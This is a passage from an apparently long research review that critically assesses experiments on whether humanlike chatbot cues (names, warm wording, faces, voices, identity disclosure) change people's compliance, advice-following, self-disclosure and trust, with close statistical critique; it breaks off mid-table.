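Adam and colleagues thought that humanlike wording works by creating social presence, the feeling of being in contact with someone. They measured it with statements such as "There is a sense of human warmth in the interaction with the chatbot". The humanlike chatbot, Alex, scored about 1.3 points higher than the plain version on a seven-point scale. They then ran a mediation analysis, which splits the effect of the wording into a part that goes through social presence and a part that doesn't. The part through social presence was 0.65 in log odds, with an interval from 0.16 to 1.29. The remaining part was 0.81 but not significant. They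 concluded that social presence mediated the effect.

The analysis can't establish that a feeling of social presence led people to agree, because the experiment randomised the chatbot's wording and not the feeling. Friendly people may both rate a chatbot as warm and agree to its requests. Participants also rated social presence after answering the request, so those who had just said yes may have described the chat more kindly to justify their choice.

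Even if we take the estimates at face value, social presence doesn't appear to be the main explanation. The part of the effect that doesn't go through social presence is larger than the part that does, and is non-significant only because the sample is so small. Adam and colleagues also predicted that the small request would work better on people who felt more social presence, since they would care more about seeming consistent, but found no significant sign of this.

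*Will you donate money to a chatbot?* (2024) tested a request for a donation. The chatbot did not pretend to be human, and common humanlike cues did not make people more willing to give. Perhaps cues help with favours that are free but not with ones that cost money. However, the two experiments differ in too many other ways to establish this, and the donation study measured what people said they would give rather than what they gave.

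### Customers with clothes to sell

Field experiments avoid the problem of polite volunteers. Schanke, Burtch and Ray (2020), in *Estimating the Impact of 'Humanizing' Customer Service Chatbots*, worked with an American retailer that buys used clothes from customers. A chatbot on Facebook Messenger asked what the customer had to sell and made a cash offer. Customers who accepted gave their full name, address and phone number and received a shipping label.

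The researchers randomly switched three humanlike features on or off for each of 323 customers. The first, which they called social presence, combined a human name, casual language and signs that the chatbot was reading and typing. The second was a delay that matched a human typing speed, and the third was a joke before the offer. With no features, 2.6% of customers completed the process. One feature added 6.7 percentage points, two added 5.0 and three added 10.8, but only the increase with three features was significant at the 5% level.

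Only 27 customers in the whole experiment completed the process, so these percentages are based on very few sales. If the features were assigned about evenly, roughly 40 customers got none of them and 40 got all three, so the main result compares about one sale with about five. An exact test on those counts gives p = 0.20.

Schanke and colleagues then ran a larger experiment at the same retailer, testing only the social presence package on 546 customers. The package raised completed transactions by about 5 percentage points (p = 0.046). This is better evidence because the experiment tested one prediction on new customers and measured real transactions. But the result was only just significant, with a confidence interval from almost zero to about 10 points, and the same team ran both experiments.

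The experiment also changed the humanlike cues and the bot's stated identity at the same time. The version without social presence opened with "Hello I am an automated service bot", and the other with "Hi I'm Teddy". Only the first group read that they were dealing with a machine. The 5-point difference could come from Teddy's name and manner, from not announcing that it was a bot, or from both.

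Schanke and colleagues tried to rule out the announcement as an explanation. They had 52 online workers try the most humanlike chatbot under either its human name or the title "Customer Service Chatbot". The workers liked the version with the title somewhat better (p < 0.10). Schanke and colleagues concluded that the extra sales did not depend on hiding the machine's identity. That conclusion goes too far, because the workers had no clothes to sell and the test measured how much they liked the chatbot. The result does make it less likely that disclosing the chatbot's identity put customers off.

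In the first experiment, Schanke and colleagues randomly varied the cash offers around $3.50 per item. Customers' decisions depended more on the size of the offer when the chatbot had all three humanlike features than when it had none. The researchers suggest that a humanlike chatbot makes customers think about fairness, as they would when haggling with a person. There were few sales, so this is only tentative evidence against the idea that humanlike cues make people easier to exploit. Still, it is a reason not to treat a higher completion rate as a sign of weaker judgement.

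### Telling customers that the caller is a machine

*Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019) analysed a field experiment that bears on how much one sentence about identity could matter. More than 6,200 customers received sales calls from either a chatbot or a human worker. The customers were borrowers with good repayment records and the calls offered them a loan renewal, according to *Are chatbots catching up to human salesmen*, a post on the trade blog New Neuromarketing. The chatbot had a female voice with carefully tuned pitch and speed.

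The chatbot sold as well as proficient workers and four times as well as inexperienced ones when it did not disclose that it was a chatbot. Disclosing this at the start reduced purchases by more than 79.7%. For example, if 20 in 100 customers would otherwise have bought, only about four would after the disclosure. Customers who knew they were talking to a chatbot were curt and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

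This result is about identity framing. It doesn't show that a humanlike voice increases loan sales, because customers who learned they were talking to a bot also heard a humanlike voice and still bought far less. But it matters for interpreting the clothing experiment, where a much weaker reaction to the words "automated service bot" could account for the whole gain.

The fall is also much larger than the meta-analyses would suggest, since they found little average difference between how people behave towards machines and towards humans. An unsolicited sales call may be a special case, since the customer has no reason to stay on the line. Luo and colleagues found a smaller effect among customers with experience of AI, so the reaction may have weakened since 2019.

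Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied calls to borrowers who had missed a payment, where compliance means paying. AI callers were substantially less effective than human ones. Switching to human callers after six days closed much of the gap, but a year later borrowers whom the AI had called first had still repaid slightly less. The AI and human callers differed in skill as well as identity, so the study can't separate the effects of the two, and it didn't test humanlike cues. Choi and colleagues suggest that an AI may be worse at getting promises that feel binding. If they are right, the foot-in-the-door technique should also work less well for a machine, because it relies on people wanting to honour earlier agreements.

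### Truck drivers and a hesitant voice

The best evidence that a cue affects compliance comes from an experiment at a Chinese freight company. Xu, Dai and Yan (2026), in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, randomly assigned 11,000 truck drivers to different versions of a phone call in which a chatbot described a load and asked whether the driver could take it. Some versions used interjections such as "well" and "super", some used fillers such as "that, uh", and some introduced the caller as an AI. The researchers varied speech and identity separately, so the effect of the speech cues can be calculated for drivers who had all been told that the caller was an AI.

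The table shows changes relative to a plain call that did not mention AI. The figures come from an analysis of 10,703 drivers in Xu, Dai and Yan's online appendix.

| Version of the call | Response to the call (percentage points) | Interest in the load (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Says it is an AI | −11.1 | +0.8 (not significant) |
| Interjections | +5.6 | +10.1 |
| Fillers | +7.3 | +19.7 |
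| Interjections and fillers | +7.3 | +13.3 |
| Interjections and fillers, says it is an AI | +1.8 (not significant) | +15.0 |

Among drivers who heard that the caller was an AI, humanlike speech raised interest by about 14 percentage points (15.0 minus 0.8), with an interval of roughly 11 to 17. This is a big change, equivalent to a d of about 0.3, given that a little over a third of drivers expressed interest after the plain call. With nearly 1,800 drivers per group, a difference this large would be very unlikely by chance alone.

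The experiment measured whether drivers intended to accept a load, not whether they took one. Saying yes committed them to very little, because the chatbot did not discuss the price and said that someone would do so later. UNC Kenan-Flagler Business School's *Making voice chatbots more effective by design*, an account of the research for the public, nevertheless reports that drivers accepted more orders. Xu, Dai and Yan also graded the strength of each driver's interest. For the strongest grade, the humanlike call that included an AI disclosure gained only 1.3 points over the plain call, which was not significant. Fillers alone gained a significant 3.1 points. Most of the overall effect came from drivers with moderate or low interest.

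It is also unclear whether the drivers believed they were talking to an AI. The chatbot announced this only briefly, with "I am an AI customer service", and later called itself "the dispatcher". A driver who had just heard it stammer "Eh, that, uh" may have missed the announcement or doubted it. If so, part of the 14 points comes from drivers who thought they were talking to a person. Asking the drivers afterwards who had called them would have settled this.

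Fillers may also work because they slow down a sentence full of place names, giving a driver on a noisy road more time to take it in. This could explain why fillers alone did better than fillers with interjections, although the second version should in theory have sounded at least as human. If humanlikeness itself caused the effect, adding more of it should not have reduced drivers' interest by 6 points.

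The drivers also reacted differently from Luo and colleagues' borrowers when the chatbot said it was an AI. Fewer drivers responded, but just as many were interested in the load, so those who didn't respond because of the disclosure probably didn't want the work anyway. People seem to mind dealing with a machine less when they want what it is offering more, and truck drivers make their living from such calls, whereas few people are hoping for a call about a loan.

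The experiment meets the standard on random assignment and statistical power, and partly meets it on behaviour. Neither the abstract nor the appendix mentions preregistration. No independent team appears to have closely replicated this result, the clothing result or any other effect of humanlike cues on compliance.

### Following advice, including bad advice

Agreeing to a survey or a delivery does users little harm. The greater worry is that a humanlike chatbot will get people to follow advice they should reject. One reason to doubt this is that, in a ten-country experiment by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, humanlike design made a chatbot seem more human but not significantly more competent or intelligent. People who want good advice should care mostly about competence.

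*Trust Me, I'm a Chatbot* (Oleksa, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, tested how the wording of a chatbot's advice affected 108 people. They judged four moral dilemmas, such as whether a junior accountant should report a mentor's misconduct, on a scale from 0 to 100. A chatbot then recommended a different position, usually 15 to 20 points away. It used neutral wording, used warm wording, or said "we" and treated the dilemma as a shared problem. On average, people moved 19% of the way towards the neutral chatbot's advice, 26% towards the warm one's and 14% towards the advice of the one that said "we". These differences were not statistically significant (p = .254).

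The experiment is weak evidence on whether warmth works, because participants rated the chatbot designed to be warm slightly *less* warm than the neutral one. They also felt no stronger sense of sharing a situation with the chatbot that said "we", although it used the word often in the transcripts. Because the sample was small, the difference between the warm and neutral chatbots (d = 0.21) has a wide interval, from about −0.25 to 0.67, which includes both a harmful effect and a substantial helpful one.

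Oleksa also found that people who were unsure of their first answer followed the warm chatbot more than the neutral one. The finding is plausible, since unsure people have more reason to look for guidance, but it came from an exploratory analysis after the main test had failed.

An earlier pilot for the thesis suggests that a chatbot's conduct can matter more than its tone. The chatbot refused to change its position when participants argued with it. Participants moved away from its advice in about 27% of the trials, and one wrote, "If you're being stubborn, then I'll be stubborn too". The pilot had only 12 participants and no comparison group, but the comment describes a social reaction that makes people comply less.

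Oleksa's dilemmas had no right answers, so they can't show whether cues make people accept wrong ones. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) offers the most direct support for the worry about bad advice. People searched for information with a chatbot that was sometimes wrong, and they agreed with its wrong answers more often when it was warm. Warmth also increased agreement with correct answers, but not significantly.

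The evidence that warmth makes people less critical is still weak. Its effect was significant for wrong answers and not for right ones, but the two effects may be the same size. Warmth had no significant effect on whether people checked the chatbot's answers, or on how accurate their final answers were. If it had led many people into error, accuracy should have fallen. Warmth may make people a little more agreeable in general, which does harm when the chatbot is wrong and good when it is right.

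*What's the Difference?* (2026) compared a humanlike voice with a machinelike one in a system that helps people diagnose their own symptoms. Participants rated the two voices very differently for warmth, naturalness and trust. But the choice of voice had no measurable effect on confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that agrees with what one already believes. The system's recommendations did affect it. Participants rated both voices as fairly artificial, so a more convincing voice might have had more effect.

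In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided how much real money to donate after discussing it with an AI chatbot, another person or nobody. They found the AI more trustworthy and more convincing than the human adviser, but donations did not differ between the three groups. The experiment doesn't test humanlike cues, because the advisers differed in both identity and what they said. But it does show that people can call an adviser convincing without acting differently.

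It also shows why a null result from a test of humanlike cues can be uninformative. If advice has no effect on donations, a friendlier version will probably have none either, even if friendliness makes people more likely to follow other advice. A useful experiment would need advice that people do follow, some of it wrong, and participants who lose money when they follow the wrong advice. There appears to be no large preregistered experiment of this kind on humanlike cues.

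## Telling personal things to a chatbot

Companies and clinics often want people to reveal more about themselves. An insurer sets its prices partly by its customers' health, and a doctor treats a patient better when the doctor knows how much the patient really drinks. But revealing more is a privacy risk if whoever runs the chatbot keeps or misuses the answers. Researchers have made opposite predictions about how humanlike cues affect disclosure.

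One prediction is that humanlike cues increase disclosure by creating rapport. People open up to someone who listens, sympathises and reveals something in return, so they may also open up to a chatbot that does these things. Another prediction is that the cues reduce disclosure by making people feel judged. People have more reason to hide shameful things from another person than from a form. Suppose that Nora, the insurer's chatbot, asks customers whether they have ever had treatment for depression. Her sympathetic remarks might put them at ease, or her face might make them want to look healthy. Both effects could occur at once and cancel out, so finding no average effect would not refute either prediction.

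### Who is listening?

The best-known evidence for the fear of judgement comes from an experiment with a virtual interviewer. She was an animated woman on a screen who asked about people's sleep and mood, nodded and said things like "I'm sorry to hear that". In *It's Only a Computer* (2014), Gratch, Lucas and colleagues told some participants that a computer program controlled her. They told the others that a colleague in another room was operating her and could see and hear them. After the interview, participants rated how afraid they had been of making a bad impression. They also filled in a questionnaire designed to detect people who describe themselves too favourably.

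People who thought they were talking to a program scored 16.5 for fear, compared with 18.6 for the others. The paper gives this difference as d = 0.75, but its own averages and test statistic imply only about 0.39, with an interval from roughly 0.05 to 0.7. The people who thought they were talking to a program also described themselves less flatteringly (d = 0.37, right at the threshold of significance). Whether a person or a program really controlled the interviewer made no significant difference to either result.

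Gratch and colleagues recruited 239 people but analysed only 154. They apparently dropped more than 50 for giving the wrong answer when asked who had controlled the interviewer. The analysis therefore compares only people who accepted what the researchers told them, and these people may differ in other ways from those who didn't. The conference paper also relied on what participants said about their fear and themselves, and didn't measure what they revealed. A later journal article on the experiment adds observations of the participants, according to USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Dr. Gale Lucas's Human-AI Interaction Research Featured in Fast Company*.

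The experiment tested identity framing, since everyone saw the same face and heard the same sympathetic remarks. It also changed whether participants thought a stranger was listening at that moment, and one participant complained that they would have talked more if nobody had been there. People have good reason to be guarded when someone is listening, so the result doesn't show that a drawn face makes people guarded when they know nobody is.

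Gratch and colleagues cite a study by Vardoulakis in which patients who dealt repeatedly with a virtual human described themselves more flatteringly over time, while those who used a text system described themselves less flatteringly. This fits the idea that a humanlike figure makes people feel judged, and it suggests that the effect may not show up in a single session.

Zhou, Corbett and colleagues' meta-analysis of experiments on identity framing found almost no average difference in disclosure, which suggests that people aren't generally more open with machines than with humans. Fear of a human listener may matter for some topics, but it doesn't seem to affect disclosure much on average.

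### Warm and mechanical wording

The best evidence for the rapport prediction concerns how a chatbot talks. Chen, Li and Ham (2024), in *Different dimensions of anthropomorphic design cues*, had 248 people in China watch a video of someone asking a chatbot for help with insomnia. The chatbot's picture showed either a cartoon person or a robot, and it wrote in either a humanlike or mechanical style. Participants imagined that they were the user and rated how willing they would be to tell the chatbot various things, from their taste in music to their health and the length of their longest relationship. The table shows the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

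| Picture | Humanlike style | Mechanical style |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 5.36 | 4.05 |
| Robot | 5.08 | 4.47 |

The humanlike style raised willingness by almost a full point (d ≈ 0.76, interval roughly 0.5 to 1.0). The picture made no significant difference overall, but the effect of the style depended on it. Chen and colleagues interpret this interaction as a benefit of consistent cues. They suggest that a human face leads people to expect human conversation, so a mechanical reply disappoints them.

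The evidence that consistency between picture and style matters is weak. The interaction was only just significant (p = 0.032), and the choice of picture made no significant difference within either style. Consistency is also a poor guide to design, because the robot picture did better with the mismatched humanlike style than with the matching mechanical one. If these results hold, the humanlike style is the better choice with either picture.

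Even the large effect of style may not be due to humanlikeness. The mechanical chatbot asked the user to "Please enter a question" and finished with "Conversation closed". The humanlike one promised advice suited to the user's problem, said that ten minutes of meditation a day could help and ended with encouragement. It may have seemed more helpful, and people have more reason to describe a health problem to a system that might solve it. Chen and colleagues found that people also felt their data was more secure with the humanlike chatbot, and argue that this feeling made people more willing to disclose. But they didn't randomly vary the feeling, so they can't show that it had this effect.

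*Talking Like a Human* (Kumar, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, reports a much smaller experiment with a mental health chatbot. Thirty people went through scripted conversations with one of two versions. One was neutral and formal. The other used humour, emojis, small talk and typing delays, and adapted its replies to the participant's answers. Participants read the chatbot's questions, imagined answering them and rated their willingness to answer from 1 to 5, but never told it anything personal.

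Kumar reports no significant effects, but the experiment is weak evidence that humanlike wording has no effect. Average willingness was 3.69 with the humanlike chatbot and 2.83 with the neutral one, a difference of about d = 0.8. The p-value of 0.040 was below the usual threshold of 0.05 but above the 0.0167 that Kumar had set to allow for several tests. With 15 people per group, the confidence interval for d runs from just above zero to about 1.5. Kumar had calculated that the experiment needed 204 participants.

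Both experiments suggest that people become more willing to disclose, but neither shows that they would reveal more. Watching a video about somebody else's insomnia is very different from typing in one's own medical history. People may also rate a friendly chatbot higher out of politeness, since the rating has no consequences for them.

People who use chatbots in daily life give similar accounts. Almost all the participants interviewed for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026) said they shared more when a chatbot seemed empathetic. One had talked to a chatbot about grieving for their father and felt understood when it referred to their earlier conversations. But one participant felt manipulated when a chatbot acknowledged their frustration without dealing with the problem. Sharing more could also make a chatbot seem more empathetic, because it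 can respond more personally to someone who has already told it a lot.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks by text, with a neutral voice or with a more expressive one. People disclosed more by text than by voice, even though the voice users spent more time with the chatbot each day. A few of the interviewees had expected the opposite and avoided talking to chatbots aloud because they thought they would get carried away and reveal too much. Typing differs from speaking in many ways, so the experiment doesn't show that humanlike voices make people cautious, but it is evidence against the idea that people always disclose the most to the most humanlike version.

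### Faces

The results for faces conflict. Chen and colleagues' review of earlier experiments includes one by Pickard and Roster in which people disclosed more to an agent without a face than to one with a humanlike face. In another, by Kang and Kang, humanlike images reduced disclosure. In a third, by Lee and Lee, giving a therapy chatbot a more humanlike profile picture made no significant difference. In Sah and Peng's study of a health website, humanlike pictures made people more self-conscious and less open, while humanlike language made them more open.

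On the other side, Chen and colleagues cite *Tell me, what are you most afraid of?* (Stock, Schlögl and Groth, 2023) as showing that people disclose more to a chatbot with a humanlike face, but the paper's result is much narrower. Stock and colleagues had 178 people, mostly under 35, answer personal questions from a chatbot with a stylised photo of a woman, a drawing of a robot or no picture. Four of the questions were open, asking what people liked doing with friends or family, what they disliked about their looks, what scared them most and why they loved someone. The researchers counted the words in each answer and rated its depth, for example by how much sensitive information or admission of failure it contained.

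Only the question about people's greatest fear produced significant differences. People wrote longer and deeper answers to it when they saw the woman than when they saw the robot or no picture, which is the opposite of what Stock and colleagues had predicted. Comparing the woman with each alternative on two measures and four questions takes 16 tests, so some would probably come out significant by chance. Of the four significant differences, only the one in depth between the woman and the robot (p = 0.002, or about d = 0.6) would survive a strict correction for 16 tests. It may be a real effect on one question, but there is no obvious reason why a face should make people more open about their fears and not about their looks.

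Another of their results may even support the idea that people fear being judged. Compared with people who saw no picture, those who saw the woman's photo said they had more often offered their seat to strangers. Stock and colleagues count this as greater disclosure, but people exaggerate good behaviour like this when they want to impress someone. Without knowing how often the participants gave up their seats, we can't tell whether the photo made them disclose more or exaggerate more.

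Tourangeau, Couper and Steiger found almost no effect of humanlike cues on self-presentation. Their survey experiments were much larger and are a better guide, though automated surveys are far less conversational than a modern chatbot.

### Longer answers and truer ones

The experiments measure disclosure in different ways, so their results are hard to compare. Participants' ratings of their willingness to disclose measure intention rather than behaviour. Word counts do measure behaviour, but someone can write 200 words about a holiday and reveal nothing private, so length may measure interest in the conversation instead. Ratings of an answer's depth come closest to what most people mean by disclosure, but they depend on the reader's judgement and, like the other two measures, don't show whether the answer is true.

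*Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) describes a small experiment by Warren-Smith, Laban and colleagues in which 22 people each talked to two identical chatbots. The researchers introduced one as "Chatbot D12" and the other as a human research assistant called "Sam". People wrote more to Sam and felt they had disclosed more, but their answers to D12 expressed stronger emotions, so word count alone is a limited measure of disclosure here. Participants trusted the two about equally.

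When each person uses both versions, 80% power requires about 7.8 / d² people, where d is the average effect divided by how much the effect varies between people (its standard deviation). With 22 people, the experiment could reliably detect only a fairly large effect, of d ≈ 0.6 or more. Kumar's two groups of 15 could reliably detect only an effect of about 1.0 or more at the usual significance threshold, and the effect would have to be even larger at the threshold Kumar used. The significant result from the 22-person experiment may therefore greatly exaggerate the effect, and Kumar's non-significant result is compatible with a large benefit.

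Most participants also suspected that Sam was a chatbot. Laban concludes that the introduction alone changed their behaviour, whether or not they believed it. That is possible, but participants who suspected a chatbot may not have been sure, and may have written more in case a real person was reading. Everyone also met both versions, so they could easily see what the researchers were comparing and act accordingly.

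A larger, preregistered project gives a better estimate. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) had German university students exchange answers to increasingly personal questions with a partner, whose answers had been written in advance by other students or an AI model. In the part that tested identity framing, the same texts carried a human label for some of the 334 students and an AI label for others.

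In a study by Kleinert and colleagues, students who thought their partner was human wrote 198 words on average, compared with 182 for those who thought it was an AI (d ≈ 0.25). If the true effect on length is that size, a study of 22 people would have only about a 20% chance of detecting it. The share of words about the writer, emotions or other people was almost the same in both groups (p = 0.82), and an effect on this share larger than about 0.25 in either direction is unlikely. Longer answers with the same share of personal words contain more of them in total, so the human label may have increased disclosure slightly. The study's main analyses, on how close people felt to their partner, were preregistered, but the analyses of language were exploratory.

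The other part of the project suggests that what a partner says may matter more than its label. All the students in this part thought they were talking to a human. The AI's answers to the most personal questions contained more self-disclosing language than the human-written answers, and students who read them used slightly more of it in return (d ≈ 0.3, p = 0.049). This reciprocity is consistent with the rapport prediction. However, the result is only just significant, and it may not apply to people who know that their partner is a machine with no childhood or friends.

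Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, counted the personal facts that people gave away to chatbots. They randomly assigned 502 people to an ordinary chatbot or to one of several that tried to collect personal data. Some asked bluntly, some offered useful answers first, and others responded with empathy. The empathetic chatbots obtained more personal information than the ordinary one, which rarely asked for any, but significantly less than the blunter ones.

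This result is weaker evidence against the rapport prediction than it seems, because many people lied to the blunter chatbots. Zhan and colleagues checked some participants' answers against their details on the recruitment platform and confirmed 40 cases of false data. Of these, 33 were from people who used the two blunter types of chatbot and four from people who used the empathetic type, although the groups were about the same size. People also saw the empathetic chatbots as less of a privacy risk than the blunter ones, and trusted them about as much as the ordinary one. Counting an invented job as a disclosure overstates how much personal information the blunter chatbots collected, and the published totals don't show which type collected the most true information.

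The effect of empathy therefore depends on whether one counts facts or honest answers. The empathetic chatbots also differed from the others in several ways, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from warmth. It does suggest that asking people for personal details greatly increases disclosure. More than 90% of people disclosed something to the chatbots that tried to collect data, compared with 24% on a form that invited them to share details in return for a more personal chat.

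### Sensitive questions

Both predictions could be right if rapport matters more for ordinary questions and fear of judgement matters more for sensitive ones. Kumar reviewed five experiments on humanlike conversation that seem to fit this pattern. Two found more disclosure about shopping or academic services, two found less disclosure about alcohol or personal finance, and one on course evaluations found no significant effect. But the experiments differed in much more than the topic, and it is easy to find a pattern in only five results after seeing them.

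Kumar then tested the idea directly, with questions of low, medium and high sensitivity. If the idea were right, the humanlike chatbot's advantage should have shrunk or reversed as the questions became more sensitive. Instead, it was 0.74 points for the least sensitive questions, 0.91 for the middle group and 0.93 for the most sensitive. These results don't support the predicted pattern, but the sample was much too small to rule it out.

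The order of the questions may matter as well. *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (2025) compared a chatbot that presented itself as a companion who remembered past conversations with one that presented itself as a stranger each time. Each participant talked to one of them on two days, about emotions on one day and facts on the other. Those who started with emotions felt more comfortable confiding in the stranger. Those who started with facts showed no such difference and enjoyed the companion more. Some found the companion intrusive unless they had first built rapport through low-risk questions. Both predictions could plausibly be true, then, but these findings concern comfort and enjoyment, not how much people revealed.

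The evidence is stronger for comparisons between a computer and a human interviewer. Gratch and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Weisband and Kiesler in which people revealed more in computer-based assessments than in traditional ones, especially about illegal, unethical or stigmatised behaviour. Those computers mostly showed questions on a screen, without a face or a personality. The finding supports using a machine to ask about drug use, but it doesn't show that making the machine look human would undo the benefit.

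It is unclear whether humanlike cues increase or decrease what people actually disclose, for both ordinary and sensitive questions. Warm wording probably makes people say they are more willing to disclose, while studies of faces have found effects in both directions. If the insurer wants honest answers about depression, assuring customers that no employee will read them, provided that is true, would probably help more than changing Nora's face.

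## Warm wording, emojis and voices

In the disclosure experiments, a chatbot's wording had a clearer effect than its picture. Wording is also the easiest humanlike cue to change, since a developer can make a modern chatbot friendlier by adding a sentence to its instructions. But most experiments on tone, emojis and voice rely on self-reports and don't measure behavior.

*Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* (Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments with German adults. In the first, 862 people read a news article about an AI chatbot that had answered patients' questions better than doctors. The article stressed either the benefits or the risks of AI, and it described the chatbot as warm and empathetic, as precise and objective, or as neither. The table shows how much each description changed trust in AI, on a scale from 1 to 7,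 compared with the article that used neither.

| Description of the chatbot | Article about risks | Article about benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Machinelike (precise, objective) | +0.48 | 0.00 |
| Humanlike (warm, empathetic) | +0.28 | −0.12 |

The machinelike description raised trust by about d = 0.36, but only among people who had read about the risks. Silva Luna and colleagues had predicted that it would help most among those who read about the benefits. They later suggested that it had reassured worried readers, which is plausible but needs its own test. The gain from the humanlike description was no longer significant after a correction for multiple tests. The two descriptions also differed by only 0.1 to 0.2 points, which could easily be chance, so the experiment doesn't show that a machinelike description works better than a warm one.

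Participants never used this chatbot and only read a journalist's description of it. "Precise and objective" is a claim about quality, and it gives readers who believe it a good reason to trust the chatbot more, which a gear icon or a flatly worded sentence does not.

In the second experiment, 868 people asked a working chatbot about brain-computer interfaces. Half talked to "Kai", which had a human avatar and a warm style, and half to "InfoBot", which had a chip icon and wrote concisely. People felt a stronger personal connection with Kai, by 0.54 points on a seven-point scale (d ≈ 0.5). Silva Luna and colleagues call this parasocial interaction, a one-sided sense of relationship like the one viewers can have with a television presenter.

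The stronger connection did not come with more trust. Among people who had first read an article about the risks of AI, trust in Kai was 0.15 points lower than trust in InfoBot (interval −0.37 to 0.07). When we include people who read a more positive article, the published figures imply an average difference of about −0.17 (interval roughly −0.32 to −0.02). That difference would not be statistically significant after correcting for the five outcomes, so it is only weak evidence that the humanlike design reduced trust, but much stronger evidence that the design did not increase trust substantially. Kai also did no better than InfoBot on credibility, usefulness or people's intention to use such a chatbot, and the experiment did not measure trust behaviour.

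Silva Luna and colleagues departed from their preregistration in one respect. They had planned to exclude anyone who gave identical answers throughout more than one block of questions, but this would have removed about three quarters of the participants. Before analysing any data, they raised the threshold to five blocks. The change is sensible, because some blocks had only three questions and an attentive person could easily answer all three alike.

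### Indirect effects

Silva Luna and colleagues nevertheless report that the humanlike chatbot raised trust indirectly. Kai gave people a stronger feeling of social presence, and people who felt more social presence reported more trust. Multiplying these two results gives an indirect gain of 0.26 points (interval 0.18 to 0.36). The calculation relies on a simple equation:

overall effect = (effect of cue on feeling × link between feeling and trust) + direct effect

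Since the overall effect was about −0.17, the direct effect must be roughly −0.4. Silva Luna and colleagues suggest that the direct and indirect effects are both real, because people can feel connected to a chatbot and still doubt that it is useful or safe.

An indirect effect is weaker evidence than a difference between randomised groups because, as in the experiment with the bank's chatbot, researchers randomise the cue but not the feeling. An analysis can show an indirect effect even when the feeling has no effect on trust. Suppose that giving Nora a face raises ratings of social presence by 0.5 points but doesn't change trust, and that cheerful customers give higher ratings on every question. Among customers who saw the same version, each extra point of social presence therefore goes with 0.6 points more trust. Multiplying 0.5 by 0.6 gives an indirect effect of 0.3 points on trust. Because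 the total effect is zero, the analysis also gives a direct effect of −0.3, although neither effect is real.

The results for Kai also show a positive indirect effect and a negative direct one. They could reflect two real, opposing effects or differences in how generously people answer questionnaires. To find out, researchers would have to vary social presence in several ways and check whether trust changes with it each time. The answer doesn't matter to a company choosing between Kai and InfoBot, because the company gets the overall effect either way.

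This method can detect an effect too small to show up in a comparison between groups, but only if the feeling causes the trust, which the method assumes.

The financial-advice experiment in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* depends even more on this assumption. Its 1,256 participants asked a chatbot how to invest their savings, and the chatbot had one of eight combinations of name, picture and communication style. The paper concludes that anthropomorphism indirectly reduces perceived risk by increasing trust. Yet none of the three cues significantly changed participants' confidence in the chatbot's competence or their sense of its goodwill, the two kinds of trust measured. With about 628 people on each side of every comparison, the experiment had around 94% power to detect an effect of d = 0.2.

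The paper's indirect effect starts from participants' ratings of how humanlike the chatbot seemed, which were not randomised. People who gave higher ratings also reported more trust in the chatbot's competence (a correlation of 0.39) and goodwill (0.59), and those who trusted its competence more saw less risk in its advice. However, people who found the chatbot more humanlike saw slightly more risk overall (0.10). The conclusion that anthropomorphism reduces perceived risk therefore describes one indirect path, not the overall association.

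The paper defends this choice by arguing that people can find the same interface humanlike to different degrees, so how humanlike they find it should predict trust better than the design does. It does, but a person's rating also reflects their general attitude to AI, which could raise both the rating and the trust. The paper also correctly notes that participants' earlier experience with AI is unlikely to bias comparisons between the randomised groups, but the indirect effect isn't such a comparison.

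Even if every link were causal, the effect on perceived risk would be negligible. The humanlike communication style raised ratings of humanlikeness by 0.29 points. Each point of humanlikeness was associated with 0.22 points more trust in competence, and each point of trust with 0.32 points less perceived risk. Multiplying these figures gives a reduction of 0.02 points on a seven-point scale, or about d = 0.013. An experiment would need nearly 100,000 people per group to detect this reliably.

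*Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* (2026) is a near-replication of a 2019 experiment by Liebrecht and Van der Weegen on "conversational human voice", a personal, informal style of writing. It partly reproduced the original results, with generally smaller effects. The informal style increased social presence and, through it, improved people's attitude to the brand. This gain in liking is again indirect, which raises the same problem. The style had no significant overall effect on how warm or competent people found the chatbot.

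The replication supports the claim that informal wording makes a chatbot feel more like a social partner, but it provides little evidence about trust. Its effects were smaller than those in the original study, perhaps because the original overestimated them or because people now expect every chatbot to write fluently. Tilburg University lists both studies among its research, so the replication may not be fully independent.

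### Bundled cues

Like the insurer's two chatbots, Kai and InfoBot differ in name, picture and tone, so any of the three could be why people feel closer to Kai. If people don't trust Kai more than InfoBot, the warm tone could be raising trust while a silly-looking avatar lowers it by a similar amount. Testing these features together can show a company whether a finished design works, but not which features to keep.

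The financial-advice experiment gives a separate estimate for each cue:

| Cue | Change in rated humanlikeness (points out of 7) | d |
|---|---|---|
| Humanlike communication style | +0.29 | 0.18 |
| Photograph of a person | +0.20 | 0.13 |
| Human name | +0.01 | 0.005 |

The effect of the photograph was borderline (p = 0.050), and the name had no effect, which fits the tiny effect of names in Roesler and colleagues' robot studies. Varying three cues at once needs no extra participants for these comparisons, because each comparison uses data from everyone. Testing whether one cue changes the effect of another does need a larger sample. The "communication style" combined a friendly tone with small talk, pauses and dots that showed the chatbot was thinking, so the 0.18 isn't an estimate for warmth alone.

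*Effectiveness of Communication Competence in AI Conversational Agents for Health* (Qin, Nan and colleagues, 2025) is the best summary of the effects of wording in one field. It is a meta-analysis of 25 experiments with 4,525 people. It excludes robots and chatbots with animated bodies, which helps to separate the effects of wording from those of appearance. In most of the experiments, the more skilful chatbot responded with empathy. In others, it made small talk, told jokes, referred back to earlier conversations or talked about itself.

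| Outcome | Average effect (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
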